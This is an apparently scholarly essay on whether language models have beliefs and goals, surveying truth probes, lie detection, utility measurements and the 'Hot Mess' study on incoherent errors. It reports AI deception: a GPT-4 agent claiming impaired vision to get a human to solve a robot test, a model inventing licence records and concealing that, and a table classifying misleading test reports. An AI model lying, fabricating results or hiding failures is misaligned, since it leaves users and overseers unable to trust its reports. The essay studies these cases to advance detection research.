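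Training gives a probe the same kind of incentive, because it penalises the probe for inaccurate numbers. But the number is the probe's estimate rather than the model's. *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023) compares the probe to someone who forecasts share prices by predicting the opposite of what an always-wrong uncle says. The forecasts are accurate and depend entirely on the uncle, but they are not what he believes.

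A supposition guides reasoning only within a particular exercise, while a belief carries over to other tasks. A mathematician may suppose that a number is rational in order to derive a contradiction, and reason from that for a page without ever believing it. A model writing a detective story may likewise reason from the butler's guilt, and one of its internal states could tag "the butler did it" as true in the story. Researchers therefore can't distinguish belief from supposition with an experiment that stays within one task.

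The AI researcher Murray Shanahan argued that a bare language model, which only predicts words, doesn't believe anything. He compared it to an encyclopedia, which encodes the fact that Burundi is south of Rwanda, though nobody thinks it believes this. His argument is another case of the redescription fallacy. A model would differ from an encyclopedia if something in it *used* the fact, and experiments can look for that.

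### The first truth probes

The early experiments used models that are now several generations old, but readers need to know the experiments' mistakes to understand later work.

In 2023 Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell assembled 6,084 statements about animals, cities, companies, chemical elements, scientific facts and inventions. About half were true, such as "Tripoli is a city in Libya", and half were false, such as "Alan Turing invented the power loom". They ran the statements through Meta's OPT-6.7b and Llama 2-7b and trained probes on the activations from five layers. Each probe was a small neural network with inner layers of 256, 128 and 64 units, according to *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (2025). To check that the probes worked beyond the topics they were trained on, they trained each one on five topics and tested it on the sixth. Levinstein and Herrmann repeated the experiment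 on a larger model, LLaMA 30b, and their probes were right 69–97% of the time, depending on the topic and layer. The highest scores were for capital cities, a topic they had added that overlapped heavily with one of the training topics.

Probes of this kind need labels, so researchers can train them only on questions that people can already answer. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, had tried to do without labels by relying on logic. Their method, contrast-consistent search, takes a yes-no question and makes two statements from it, x⁺ with the answer "yes" and x⁻ with the answer "no". Exactly one of them is true. A probe p gives each statement a probability, and training reduces this loss, averaged over all the pairs:

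L = [p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}²

The first term, the consistency loss, penalises probabilities that don't add up to 1. A probe could satisfy it by answering 0.5 every time, so the second term penalises a lack of confidence. Answers of 0.5 and 0.5 have a total loss of 0.25, answers of 0.9 and 0.3 have a total loss of 0.13, and answers of 1 and 0 have none. The researchers also subtracted the average activation for "yes" statements from each "yes" statement, and did the same for "no", so that the probe couldn't simply detect which word was used.

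The loss does not depend on which statement is true, so the probe can sort statements into two groups without indicating which group is the true one. Burns and colleagues therefore scored it by whichever labelling gave the higher accuracy, which makes 50% the lowest possible score. Across ten sets of questions, the method averaged 71.2%, compared with 67.2% when the models answered the questions directly. Probes trained with labels reached 83.7%.

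In a test especially relevant to safety, the researchers put wrongly answered questions before the real one to induce more wrong answers. This had little effect on most of the models, but UnifiedQA's accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%. The probe's accuracy on the same model rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. The model seemed to still encode the right answers while it was writing wrong ones.

### What else a truth probe might detect

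Levinstein and Herrmann noticed that Azaria and Mitchell's statements contained almost no negations, so they tested the probes on sentences such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". Probes that had scored 81–83% on scientific facts scored only 37–41% on the negated facts, which is worse than guessing. A probe that detects whether the words in a sentence belong together would fail this way, because "earth", "orbit" and "sun" belong together with or without the "doesn't". They then trained new probes, adding the original facts and 550 negated statements about companies to the training data. Accuracy on the negated facts rose only to 53–60%.

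The method without labels did no better. On pairs of simple sentences and their negations, the probes achieved a very low loss but were right only 50–57% of the time. At the last layer, the average output was 0.97 for ordinary sentences and 0.04 for negated ones. The probe had learned to detect the word "not", which minimizes the loss as well as detecting truth does. Subtracting the averages hadn't prevented this.

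Better data might fix these failures, but Levinstein and Herrmann also make a conceptual objection: many properties other than truth would pass the same tests. Anyone who labels training statements has to choose ones that are clearly true or false. Nearly all the true ones will also be commonly believed, easy to verify online and accepted by scientists, so a probe could detect any of these properties instead of truth and score just as well.

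Relying on logic doesn't remove the problem. Take any proposition A, and the probabilities of A and not-A add up to 1. This still holds if A is "x is true and commonly believed", so for any property P

Pr(x and P(x)) + Pr(not-x or not-P(x)) = 1

Suppose a probe tracks what most people believe, and most people believe that bulls hate the colour red. The probe gives "bulls hate red" a score of 1 and its negation a score of 0, so its loss is zero even though the claim is false.

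This is the disjunction problem again, and it matters most when a model knows something that people don't, which is also when researchers would most like to use a probe. In such cases the truth differs from common belief, and no labelled statement can cover them because nobody could have known the correct label.

### Opposites, transfer and interventions

In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) answered the criticism with cleaner data. They wrote simple statements from templates, including 1,496 about which country a city is in, 354 about the meanings of Spanish words and 1,980 about which of two numbers is larger. They added opposite versions, such as statements with "not" or "smaller than", and joined some statements with "and" or "or".

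Negated statements help separate what is true from what is likely to appear in text. After "The city of Paris is not in", a model rates "France" as the most probable next word, which makes the sentence false. In Llama-2-70B, the largest model tested, truth and probability correlated at 0.85 for plain statements about cities and −0.63 for negated ones. Probes the researchers trained on ordinary text ending in a likely or an unlikely word did worse than chance on some of the datasets where truth and probability diverge, so the models must encode something about truth beyond plausibility.

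The simplest probe uses the average activation for true statements minus the average for false ones. In the two larger models, probes trained only on number comparisons were more than 95% accurate on statements about Spanish vocabulary. Probes that detected the word "not" or familiar facts about cities couldn't have transferred this well.

Marks and Tegmark also intervened. They showed a model a few statements marked TRUE or FALSE, followed by a new statement about a Spanish word, and added the probe's direction to the activations around the end of that statement. With D for the average probability of "TRUE" minus that of "FALSE", the effect of the edit on false statements was

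effect = (D_edited − D_false) / (D_true − D_false)

An effect of 0 means the edit changed nothing, and an effect of 1 means the model treated false statements exactly as it normally treats true ones. For edits in the other direction, an effect of 1 means the model treated true statements exactly as it normally treats false ones.

| Source of the direction | 13B model, false to true | 13B model, true to false | 70B model, false to true | 70B model, true to false |
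|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities, with negations | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| Larger than and smaller than | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.66 | 1.03 |
| Likely and unlikely text | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

In the last row, a direction taken from text unrelated to truth changed the smaller model's verdicts more than the direction from numbers did. This is probably partly because truth and probability had a correlation of 0.95 for the Spanish statements, so an edit to either would look much the same. The interventions are therefore weaker evidence about *truth* than the transfer results are.

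Marks and Tegmark acknowledge that simple, uncontroversial statements can't distinguish truth from common belief. They also found that the direction separating true from false statements sometimes differed between kinds of statement. In the 13B model, the directions for "larger than" and "smaller than" statements were opposite, while in the 70B model they lined up. At one layer of the 13B model, the directions for city statements and their negations were nearly at right angles.

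### Four standards for a belief

Each of these experiments tested for some of the properties people expect a belief to have. Azaria and Mitchell trained their probes for accuracy, and Burns and colleagues trained theirs for consistency. Herrmann and Levinstein propose four standards, which a state can meet to varying degrees. For each standard, one can describe a state that fails it but meets the other three.

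- Accuracy: what researchers read off the state should be mostly true on questions that the model ought to be able to answer. If a developer trained a model on an encyclopedia of carefully matched falsehoods, the model could tag statements consistently and rely on the tags, though most of them would be wrong.
- Coherence: the readings should fit together logically, and should extend to reworded and combined sentences. A state fails if it tags "the cup is to the right of the dog" as true and "the dog is to the left of the cup" as false, even if it is accurate about most things and guides the model's answers.
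- Uniformity: one way of decoding the state should work for every subject. A model might track truth along one direction for cities and another for numbers, and do so accurately, coherently and to good effect.
- Use: the model should rely on the state as a believer would when it determines what to write. The forecasts based on the mistaken uncle fail here. They may be accurate and coherent on every subject, but the uncle buys shares on the strength of his own predictions.

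The model trained on falsehoods seems to have beliefs, though false ones. Herrmann and Levinstein consider requiring reasonable beliefs instead of true ones, and allow that this might suit models trained on specially made data. In general they prefer accuracy because it is easier to test and because true beliefs would explain a model's success. They also say that the uniformity condition is for researchers' benefit, since a model that tracked truth piecemeal would still have beliefs in some sense. Accuracy and uniformity are therefore best understood as conditions for finding beliefs, while coherence and use come closer to defining what a belief is.

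The use criterion corresponds to one of Harding's tests for representation, but it is harder to check for truth than for grammar. Researchers who change a subject from singular to plural know which verb form should follow, but when they edit a belief, the expected output depends on the model's goal. For example, an honest model and a deceitful one write different things, even though both benefit from true beliefs.

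Herrmann and Levinstein imagine a test in which a model has to pick an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple to take out in the rain, after researchers push its state for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsehood. If the model now picks the newspaper, it was using the belief. Marks and Tegmark only asked their models to label statements TRUE or FALSE, which is very close to what they had trained their probes to do. A state could pass this labelling test without influencing which item the model would take.

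Mendozza and Søgaard (2026), in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, tested language models against all four standards. They applied linear probes to two kinds of activations: the running list of numbers that each layer adds to, and the outputs of single attention heads, which move information from one token to another. In large models the probes were highly accurate, and steering along their directions reliably changed what the models did. Probes trained on varied data yielded directions that were consistent across subjects. Coherence was only moderate in every model they tested. The results were most encouraging for single attention heads.

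The directions that Marks and Tegmark found suggest one reason for the moderate coherence. If a model represents a sentence and its negation partly along different directions, no single linear probe will give them scores that always add up to 1. Pretraining also doesn't directly reward coherence, only accurate prediction of text by many people who disagree with one another. A low coherence score therefore doesn't show whether the incoherence lies in the model, the probe or both.

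Mendozza and Søgaard conclude that language models can have propositional attitudes on some standard accounts of belief, such as minimal functionalism. This conclusion is fair for accounts with weak requirements. But the objection that the probes detect common belief instead of truth still applies, because a state that tracked common belief could meet all four standards on uncontroversial statements.

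### Are models too inconsistent to believe anything?

Language models change their answers when someone rewords a question. They state one level of confidence and act on another, and the probabilities they report often break the rules of probability. If beliefs have to be coherent, models may not have any.

Wilder points out in *Do LLMs have beliefs* that sufficiently bizarre beliefs and preferences could explain any behaviour, so attributing beliefs is useful only if there is a standard for how beliefs and actions should fit together. Even people don't fully meet such a standard, which leaves open how closely a system must meet it to count as having beliefs.

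Smolin and Wilder (2026) measured this in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*. They gave models 500 cases in each of three areas. In the first, the model had a patient's details, and the unknown was whether the patient had chronic kidney disease. In the second, it had the transcript of a game of Werewolf, in which players try to work out who is secretly the werewolf. In the third, it had to predict which of two conditions in a social science experiment would score higher. For each case, they asked the model 16 separate questions, three about how likely the unknown was and thirteen that required a decision, such as whether to screen the patient.

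If the model has a belief about a case, a single number z between 0 and 1 should predict all 16 answers. For decisions, Smolin and Wilder assumed that

log-odds of acting = α + β × log-odds of z, with β > 0

The log-odds of a probability p is log(p / (1 − p)). α and β can differ between decisions, but z must stay the same, and a higher z must always make the action more likely. The researchers estimated z from some of a model's answers and used it to predict the rest.

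For the most capable models, the predictions put two cases in the right order between 80% and 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The rate was much lower for weaker models. Allowing each case two hidden numbers instead of one did not detectably improve the predictions. When the researchers fitted the formula to two of the areas and tested it on the third, predictions for the best models remained accurate. Just asking these models for a probability gave over 90% of the full method's predictive power.

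The experiment also shows how a model can contradict itself and still have a belief. Suppose it gives an event a 60% probability, but turns down a bet that wins two points if the event happens and loses one if it doesn't. Taking that bet maximises average winnings at any probability above a third. The weaker models often required a higher probability when the researchers described a decision as a bet than when they described it in terms of the costs of errors. One z could still explain both choices, with a different threshold for each. The effect had largely disappeared in GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest model the researchers tested this way.

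A model may sometimes seem inconsistent because we treat it as a single believer. Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about a case several times from the same starting point, then asked for a probability several times after each piece of reasoning. About half the variation in the answers depended on which piece of reasoning preceded them. The same model can therefore reach different views in two conversations, and a contradiction between those views may be more like a disagreement between two believers than a lapse by one.

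Other evidence is less favourable. *Assessing the Belief Consistency of Large Language Models* (Tsujimura, Rikters and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model's belief stays the same as the text grows longer. It uses multiple-choice questions in which any option could be correct, which separates consistency from skill at finding the right answer. Size alone did not make models more consistent. Further training on code and mathematics did, but it also increased logical failures, so a model can keep the same belief and still reason badly from it.

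Models may also give up a view under pressure. *Do LLMs have core beliefs?* (2026) includes prompts designed to make them do this, such as ones in which the user insists that the model is only repeating its training data and should trust the user instead. If a model gives in, its belief may have changed, or it may just be agreeing with the user. It is hard to tell which from its answers in that conversation, so a good internal measure would be valuable here.

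The objection therefore fails as a claim about all models. It is reasonable when applied to weaker models, or to attributing a particular belief without checking that it holds up across tasks. Smolin and Wilder's success also weakens the worry that behaviour is too limited to reveal beliefs, at least for yes-or-no unknowns and one-off decisions. They didn't look for z inside the models, so someone who holds the representational account could accept every result and still ask for evidence that the models represent z internally.

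### Lying and deception

On the usual definition, a lie is a statement that the speaker believes to be false and makes in order to get someone to believe it. Some philosophers drop the last part, because a witness can lie in court knowing nobody will be fooled. Deception is broader. It is deliberately causing a false belief in any way, including through silence or a carefully chosen true statement. Invented examples of what a model might say show the differences most clearly.

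| What the model does | Statement is false | Model believes it is false | Model aims to mislead | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives a wrong date that it takes to be right | Yes | No | No | Mistake |
| Says "I am a doctor" while playing a character | Yes | Yes | No | Fiction |
| Reports a result that it made up | Yes | Yes | Yes | Lie |
| Says the tests passed, wrongly believing that they failed | No | Yes | Yes | Lie that happens to be true |
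| Lists only the tests that passed, to hide a failure | No | No | Yes | Deception without a lie |

A program that compares a model's statements with the facts would flag an honest mistake and a piece of fiction, because both are false. It would miss an attempted lie that happens to be true and a list of true statements selected to mislead. If the program could also read the model's beliefs perfectly, it would clear the mistake and catch the attempted lie. It would still confuse the fiction with a lie and miss the misleading list, because only the model's aim distinguishes fiction from lying and a misleading selection from an honest one.

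A model's own text sometimes shows both what it believes and what it is trying to do. In a 2023 example that Marks and Tegmark cite, an agent based on GPT-4 needed a person to solve a test designed to keep robots out, and claimed to have impaired vision. It had written in its private notes that it shouldn't reveal it was a robot and should make up an excuse. Without such notes, researchers need another way to identify the belief. With the MASK benchmark, they ask a model what it believes and count a conflicting statement as a lie. Smolin and Wilder point out that this assumes models have beliefs, which their results support for capable models.

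A truth probe could in principle identify what a model believes without asking it. *Search for Truth from Reasoning* (2026) suggests that this is still difficult, although it tested correct and incorrect reasoning, not deliberate lies. When models were still working towards an answer, linear probes were right only about 55% of the time on single tokens and a little over 69% on whole sentences. Probes that do well on finished statements such as "Tripoli is a city in Libya" may therefore work much less well in the middle of a model's reasoning, where a plan to mislead would form.

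The other study, *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* (2026), whose full title includes the answer "Mostly Not", used fifty labelled examples from each task to find a direction for correct answers. The directions for different tasks were nearly at right angles, so a probe for one task didn't work on another. Herrmann and Levinstein worried about this failure of uniformity, though a correct answer to a task is not quite the same as a true statement. A lie detector with the same weakness would need new examples of every kind of lie, and nobody has examples of the most worrying kinds.

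For the made-up licence records, a narrower test would be more informative than a general truth probe. Researchers could give the model a later task in which genuine records would be useful, and see whether it avoids relying on the ones it invented. They could then weaken the state that represents the records as fake. If the model then started to rely on them, that would be evidence of belief on both accounts. Researchers would still have to find out whether the model intended to mislead anyone by keeping quiet about the records.

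## Desire, goal and intention

The model did not disclose that it had invented licence records. Whether it meant to mislead anyone depends on what it was trying to achieve as well as what it believed.

### Direction of fit

In 1957 the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe imagined a man who goes shopping with a list, followed by a detective who writes down what he buys. The two lists may contain the same words. But if both say "butter" and the man bought margarine, he made a mistake in his shopping, while the detective made a mistake in writing the list.

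Philosophers call this a difference in direction of fit. A belief, like the detective's list, should match the world and is at fault if it doesn't. A desire, like the shopper's list, is satisfied when the world comes to match it, and isn't at fault before then. Someone who finds a shop shut stops believing that it is open, but may still want it to be.

An agent tends to do what it believes will bring about what it wants. A woman takes an umbrella because she wants to stay dry and believes it will rain. If she had the same belief but enjoyed getting wet, she would leave the umbrella at home. In 1984 Robert Stalnaker turned this principle into two definitions, which Goldstein and Levinstein quote. He defined an agent as wanting something if it is inclined to do what would bring that thing about if its beliefs were true. He defined it as believing something if it is inclined to do what would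 satisfy its desires if that belief and its others were true. Each definition relies on the other, so an agent's behavior is evidence about its beliefs and desires together, and more than one combination may fit it.

Desires, preferences, goals and intentions also differ from one another. Desires can conflict without being irrational, as when someone with one free evening a week wants to learn both Italian and the piano. A preference compares two things and doesn't require wanting either. Most people prefer a broken finger to a broken leg, for example. A goal is an outcome that organises what someone does over time, such as speaking Italian by the summer. An intention is a commitment to do something, such as going to the class on Tuesday. Michael Bratman argued that intentions settle what to do. Once the person has decided on the class, they stop weighing it against the piano, work out how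 to get there, and avoid making plans that clash with it.

### Why truth probes miss goals

The statement "all the tests pass" is false while a coding agent is fixing a program and becomes true when the agent succeeds. A perfect truth probe would detect that change, but it wouldn't show whether the agent had been trying to make the tests pass.

Training a probe without labels, as Burns and colleagues did, doesn't help identify desires. Their method relies on the fact that exactly one of a statement and its negation is true, but a model might have no preference between an outcome and its absence.

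Researchers could instead train a probe on goals, by giving a model various goals in its instructions and labelling its activations with those goals. But the probe might only detect which goal the instructions mention, in which case it would give the same reading whether the model had adopted the goal or merely read about it. Researchers would also have no labels for goals that nobody gave the model.

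### Utilities from choices

Decision theory offers a way to measure desires from the outside. Suppose someone prefers a week in Rome (A) to a week in a nearby cottage (B), and prefers the cottage to staying at home (C). This ranking alone doesn't show whether the cottage is almost as good as Rome or barely better than home. To find out, we offer a choice between the cottage for certain and a gamble that gives Rome with probability p and home otherwise. If p is 0, the person takes the cottage, and if p is 1, they take the gamble. Somewhere in between they are indifferent. If that happens at p = 0.7, and we set the utility of Rome at 1 and of home at 0, then

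U(B) = 0.7 × U(A) + 0.3 × U(C) = 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7

The choice of 1 and 0 is arbitrary, like the choice of 0 and 100 for the freezing and boiling points of water, but on any such scale the step from home to the cottage is seven thirds the size of the step from the cottage to Rome.

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s that anyone whose preferences meet certain conditions has utilities of this kind. The person must be able to compare any two options (completeness) and must not prefer A to B, B to C and C to A (transitivity). For any three ranked options, the person must be indifferent between the middle one and some gamble between the best and the worst (continuity). Mixing two options with the same chance of a third must not reverse the person's preference between them (independence). Such a person chooses *as if* they were maximising the average utility they can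 expect, but the proof doesn't require anything in their head to store or calculate those utilities.

### The preferences of language models

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) applied this method to 23 language models in *Utility Engineering*. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, ranging from "You receive a kayak" to an asteroid devastating the Earth. They asked each model which of two outcomes it would prefer, and it had to reply with only "A" or "B". In most experiments they asked each question ten times, and they also swapped the order of the options. Because 500 outcomes make 124,750 pairs, they asked about only a selection, focusing on pairs that seemed close in value.

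The answers varied, so they treated each outcome's utility as a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². The probability of choosing x over y is then

P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

where Φ turns a distance on the standard bell curve into a probability. If two means are 1 apart and the variances add up to 1, for example, the model should choose the better outcome about 84% of the time.

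The larger the model, the better a single set of utilities predicted its choices. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples showed circular preferences, where the model prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. In larger models, the utility of a gamble was also closer to the average utility of its possible results, even when the model had to supply the probabilities itself. For instance, the value a model put on a Democrat winning the 2028 US presidential election was close to the average value it put on individual Democratic candidates winning.

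Mazeika and colleagues also tested whether the models valued some things as means to an end. They wrote 20 scenarios in which a first step, such as working hard, changed the chance of a good result, such as a promotion. The larger the model, the more closely the value it gave the first step reflected the likely results. The pattern disappeared when they used unrealistic odds, such as hard work making promotion less likely.

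These findings held up when the researchers translated the questions, added typing errors or surrounded the questions with software logs. But a model could give coherent answers because it knows which outcomes people generally consider better. This would be a belief about what is good, and beliefs have a different direction of fit from desires. Similarly, the linear probes that predicted utilities from activations may have detected a representation of how good people generally think an outcome is. The more capable models also had more similar utilities. Mazeika and colleagues suggest that overlapping training data caused this, which would equally explain why the models had learned the same opinions.

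One test of whether the utilities guide free choices was to ask open questions, such as which painting the model would save from a museum fire. The largest models gave the option with the highest utility more than 60% of the time. This is better evidence, though the answers were still only descriptions of what the model would do.

When a model had no clear preference, it often chose the same letter whatever the order of the options. GPT-4o tended towards "A" and Claude 3.5 Sonnet towards "B". Mazeika and colleagues interpret this as the models expressing indifference in a format that doesn't allow it, and point out that averaging over both orders made the utilities fit better. But averaging removes a bias towards one letter whatever its cause, so the better fit doesn't show that the models were expressing indifference.

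Their most startling result concerned exchange rates between lives. GPT-4o's utilities implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. They also implied that it valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. The researchers derived these rates by fitting a curve for each group:

U(N) = a × ln(N) + b

Here N is the number of lives, a is how strongly the model responds to that number, and b is the value of a single life. If two groups have the same a but their b values differ by d, one life in the favoured group is worth e^(d/a) lives in the other. With d = 0.5, the exchange rate is 1.6 to 1 when a = 1 and 12 to 1 when a = 0.2. An extreme exchange rate can therefore come from strong favouritism or from a weak response to numbers. Mazeika and colleagues add that the same model may deny any such preference when asked directly, so it is unclear which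 answer would guide the model if it had to act.

They also tried to change a model's utilities by training Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, to match the votes of a simulated citizens' assembly, in which a larger model played people with profiles from US census data. Agreement with the assembly on new questions rose from 73.2% to 90.6%. When asked open questions, the model named its highest-utility option 36.6% of the time before training and 30.0% afterwards. The training changed the model's stated preferences, but those preferences predicted its answers to open questions poorly both before and after.

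### Stable dispositions to act

Stalnaker's definitions require dispositions to act, and a program that only produces text may seem to have few ways to act. Goldstein and Levinstein reply that some models control robot arms and that a person who could act only by writing would still have beliefs and desires.

Goldstein and Levinstein's early evidence comes from games. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide some money and the other accepts or refuses. If the other refuses, both get nothing. Mei and colleagues found in 2024 that an early version of ChatGPT offered more as proposer if it had already played the responder. Goldstein and Levinstein see this as a sign of strategic ability, but it is weak evidence of a goal because the earlier game was part of the text the model was continuing and could have shifted its offer for many reasons.

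Coding agents provide better evidence of goals. They break a task into parts, write and test code across many files, and try something else when a plan fails. We would expect a system with a goal to change its means while keeping the same end, and this behavior is hard to explain as a fixed habit.

Goldstein and Levinstein mention three complications in attributing desires to AI agents. The user sets the agent's objective, each session starts without memories of earlier ones, and the agent's behaviour has several sources that may conflict, including its initial training, later training and instructions. The first two seem minor, because an employee's goals often come from an employer, and a person with amnesia can still want to eat. The third is more serious, because an agent with conflicting tendencies might not want anything in particular.

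Goldstein and Levinstein regard instability as potentially the most serious threat to the idea that models have beliefs and desires. If a small change in wording produces very different behaviour, it is hard to see the model as pursuing one aim. One response is that a single aim, such as pleasing the user, explains all the different answers. This is difficult to test, since almost any polite answer could be an attempt to please. Another response is that each conversation creates a separate agent, so that one wants to win at chess and another wants to write a poem. This fits the evidence better, but it means that a goal found in one conversation may not exist in the next. They leave the question open.

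### Goals stored as text

*AI Wellbeing* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) discusses "language agents", programs that combine a language model with written records of their observations, plans and goals. Its main example is Smallville, a simulated town that Park and colleagues built in 2023 with GPT-3.5, now a very old model. Each resident had a short biography and a growing list of memories. The program selected important and relevant memories, prompted the language model to draw general conclusions from them, and then prompted it to plan the resident's day. The model could revise the plan as things happened.

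One resident's biography included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. This agent invited the town's other residents, asked what activities they would like, and used their answers in its plans. It would be hard to say what these conversations had in common without mentioning the goal.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that such agents have desires on most theories. On a dispositional theory, the agent wants a successful party because it acts in ways that would tend to produce one if its beliefs were true. Interpretivists can say that it has this desire because the desire best explains its behaviour. Jerry Fodor's representational theory requires states that can be true or false, have causal powers, and largely follow the generalisations of everyday psychology. The sentences in the file seem to meet these requirements. Philosophers have long debated whether people think in an inner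 language, and Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini point out that for these agents the language would be English.

The argument fails on some theories of desire. According to the hedonic theory, to want something to be true is to be disposed to feel pleasure when it seems true, and these agents may feel nothing. A theory that defines desire by the details of human psychology might exclude them too. Being disposed to do something also differs from finding it appealing. Warren Quinn imagined a man who has an urge to turn on every radio he sees but finds nothing appealing about doing so. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini suggest that an agent finds an action appealing when it arrives at the action by reasoning from its basic goals, which Quinn's man does not do.

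In practice, the sentence in the file has no effect until the language model reads it. The file records the goal someone assigned, but the model may also have tendencies that aren't in the file. If the model tended to agree with whoever spoke last, the agent might abandon the party after one discouraging conversation, even though the file still listed it as a goal. Researchers could test whether the agent uses the file by changing "party" to "chess club" and seeing whether its plans change. If they do, the written goal affects the agent's plans, but the agent may have other goals too.

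### Intention-like states

Claude's rhymes are the best example so far of something like an intention inside a network, because the state that represented "rabbit" concerned the model's own future output and helped produce it. An intention should also persist through distractions, lead the model to find suitable means, and disappear once the model has carried it out or found it impossible. The experiment didn't test for all of this. A coding agent's written plan fits more of Bratman's description, since the agent follows its steps and revises them, but the plan is in the text as well as in any representation the network forms of it.

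Similarly, a model that intends to mislead people about its licence records should look for another way to hide that it invented them if the first stops working. Researchers could test for this by asking it directly where the records came from. If it made up a source, concealment would become a much better explanation of its earlier silence. If it admitted inventing the records, the silence was more likely an oversight, although a cautious liar might also confess when challenged.

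### The "Hot Mess" study

Many warnings about AI assume that a powerful system would pursue a wrong goal consistently. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether models fail in that way or fail unpredictably, without furthering any goal. They ran the same model on the same task at least 30 times and divided its errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its answers differ from their average. The researchers define incoherence as variance divided by total error, so 0 means every error is the same and 1 means the errors have no consistent direction.

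For example, in an invented multiple-choice question where option A is correct, each answer is a list with a 1 for the chosen option and a 0 for each of the others. The error is the squared distance between that list and the correct one. The study's main results use a different measure of distance, but squared distance gave similar patterns.

| Answers over many runs | Bias² | Variance | Error | Incoherence |
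|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always B | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0% |
| B, C and D equally often | 1.33 | 0.67 | 2 | 33% |
| A half the time, B half the time | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 50% |
| A 99% of the time, B 1% | 0.0002 | 0.0198 | 0.02 | 99% |

The models were Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all from 2025 and now well behind the best. Their tasks were to answer science and general knowledge questions, fix 500 software problems, and answer questions about topics such as being switched off. On all of these, errors were more incoherent on tasks where the models reasoned for longer or took more actions.

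Longer tasks also tend to be harder, so Hägele and colleagues compared runs of the same task. Runs longer than the median were about as successful as shorter ones, but their errors were much more incoherent. Yet when the models were given a larger reasoning budget, incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. This suggests that length doesn't cause the incoherence. A long run may be a sign that the model was unsure how to proceed.

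The effect of model size was mixed. Larger Qwen3 models' errors were less incoherent on easy questions, but on the hardest ones incoherence stayed the same or rose, with a lot of noise. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained small networks to imitate a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As the networks got larger, bias fell faster than variance, so their ability to head for the right place improved faster than their ability to move there reliably.

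The paper also includes a 2023 survey in which five people ranked 60 animals, people, organisations and AI models by intelligence, and six others ranked them by coherence. Entities ranked as more intelligent tended to rank lower on coherence. With eleven raters, the survey is better evidence about how people use the words "intelligence" and "coherence" than about minds.

Averaging several answers reduced the variance in proportion to their number, but an agent can't use averaging to correct an action it can't undo, such as deleting a database. In an accompanying blog post, Hägele and colleagues conclude that future failures may look more like industrial accidents than the pursuit of a goal nobody trained for. Their example is an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry. They still worry about models that consistently pursue a badly chosen training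 goal, and think this problem deserves relatively more attention.

### Replies to the study

RobertM (2026), in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, objected that the study switches between its technical definition of "incoherence" and the word's ordinary meaning. The last row of the table supports this objection, because nobody would call a model that is right 99% of the time a hot mess. The measure describes a model's errors, however rare they are. An earlier abstract of *The Hot Mess of AI* called it "incoherence", and a later version uses the clearer term "error-incoherence".

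RobertM also argued that no result from the experiments could have justified conclusions about future alignment. That seems too strong for the narrow claim that long tasks produce less predictable errors, but it is fair for claims about goals. A model that always gives the same wrong answer to a physics question is biased in the study's sense, but it probably has a false belief about physics rather than a bad goal. A model with a hidden goal might answer every physics question correctly, leaving the study no errors to analyse. The researchers acknowledge that their method needs tasks with a well-defined target, which limits what it can reveal about hidden objectives.

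Another reply, *another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper*, argues that the results also fit an explanation unrelated to the models being tested. Mislabelled questions are one possible cause. If the official answer is wrong and a model gives the right one every time, the study counts this as pure bias. As models improve, mislabelled questions make up a larger share of their remaining errors on easy material, so measured incoherence would fall there. Hägele and colleagues assumed for simplicity that no labels were wrong. Mislabelling wouldn't explain the study's strongest evidence, which compares long and short runs of the same task.

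The questions about being switched off come closest to testing for goals. In one example, Sonnet 4 flipped between two opposite answers on almost every run. The researchers chose this example because it was among the most variable, but it still shows that a model can lack a settled preference on a matter safety researchers care about. Mazeika and colleagues found models' preferences much more orderly, but they averaged over repeated answers, so an unstable choice would appear in their results as near indifference.

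The two studies are compatible, since a person can have consistent preferences and still make unpredictable mistakes on a long job. When we attribute a goal to a system, we assume it would find another route to the same outcome if we blocked the first. Neither study tested this directly. Coding agents often find another route within a session, so it is reasonable to attribute goals to them within a session, with less confidence as the task gets longer. There is much less evidence for goals that persist across conversations.

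## Whether the facts settle one interpretation, and of what

A coding agent that keeps rewriting a program until its tests pass seems to want the tests to pass. It might instead want its user's approval, or it might have no aims and just follow a rule about failing tests. More evidence would rule out some of these descriptions. Since 1960, philosophers have asked whether even complete evidence about a system would rule out all but one description.

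### Radical interpretation

W. V. Quine imagined a linguist among people whose language nobody has translated. A rabbit runs past and a speaker says "Gavagai". The linguist writes down "rabbit", but wherever there is a rabbit there are also attached rabbit parts and a brief stage in a rabbit's life, so pointing can't show which of these the word means. The linguist could ask whether this gavagai is the same as that one, but would first have to translate "the same", and an odd translation of "gavagai" could still fit the answers if "the same" were translated oddly enough too. Quine concluded that rival translations could fit everything the speakers would ever say, with no further fact to make one of them correct.

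In 1973 Donald Davidson extended the problem to beliefs and called the task radical interpretation. Someone who says "it's raining" under a clear sky may have a false belief or mean something else by the words. An interpreter with only behaviour to go on must work out what the speaker believes and what the words mean at the same time. Davidson's solution was the principle of charity, under which the interpreter assumes that the speaker is mostly right and mostly consistent.

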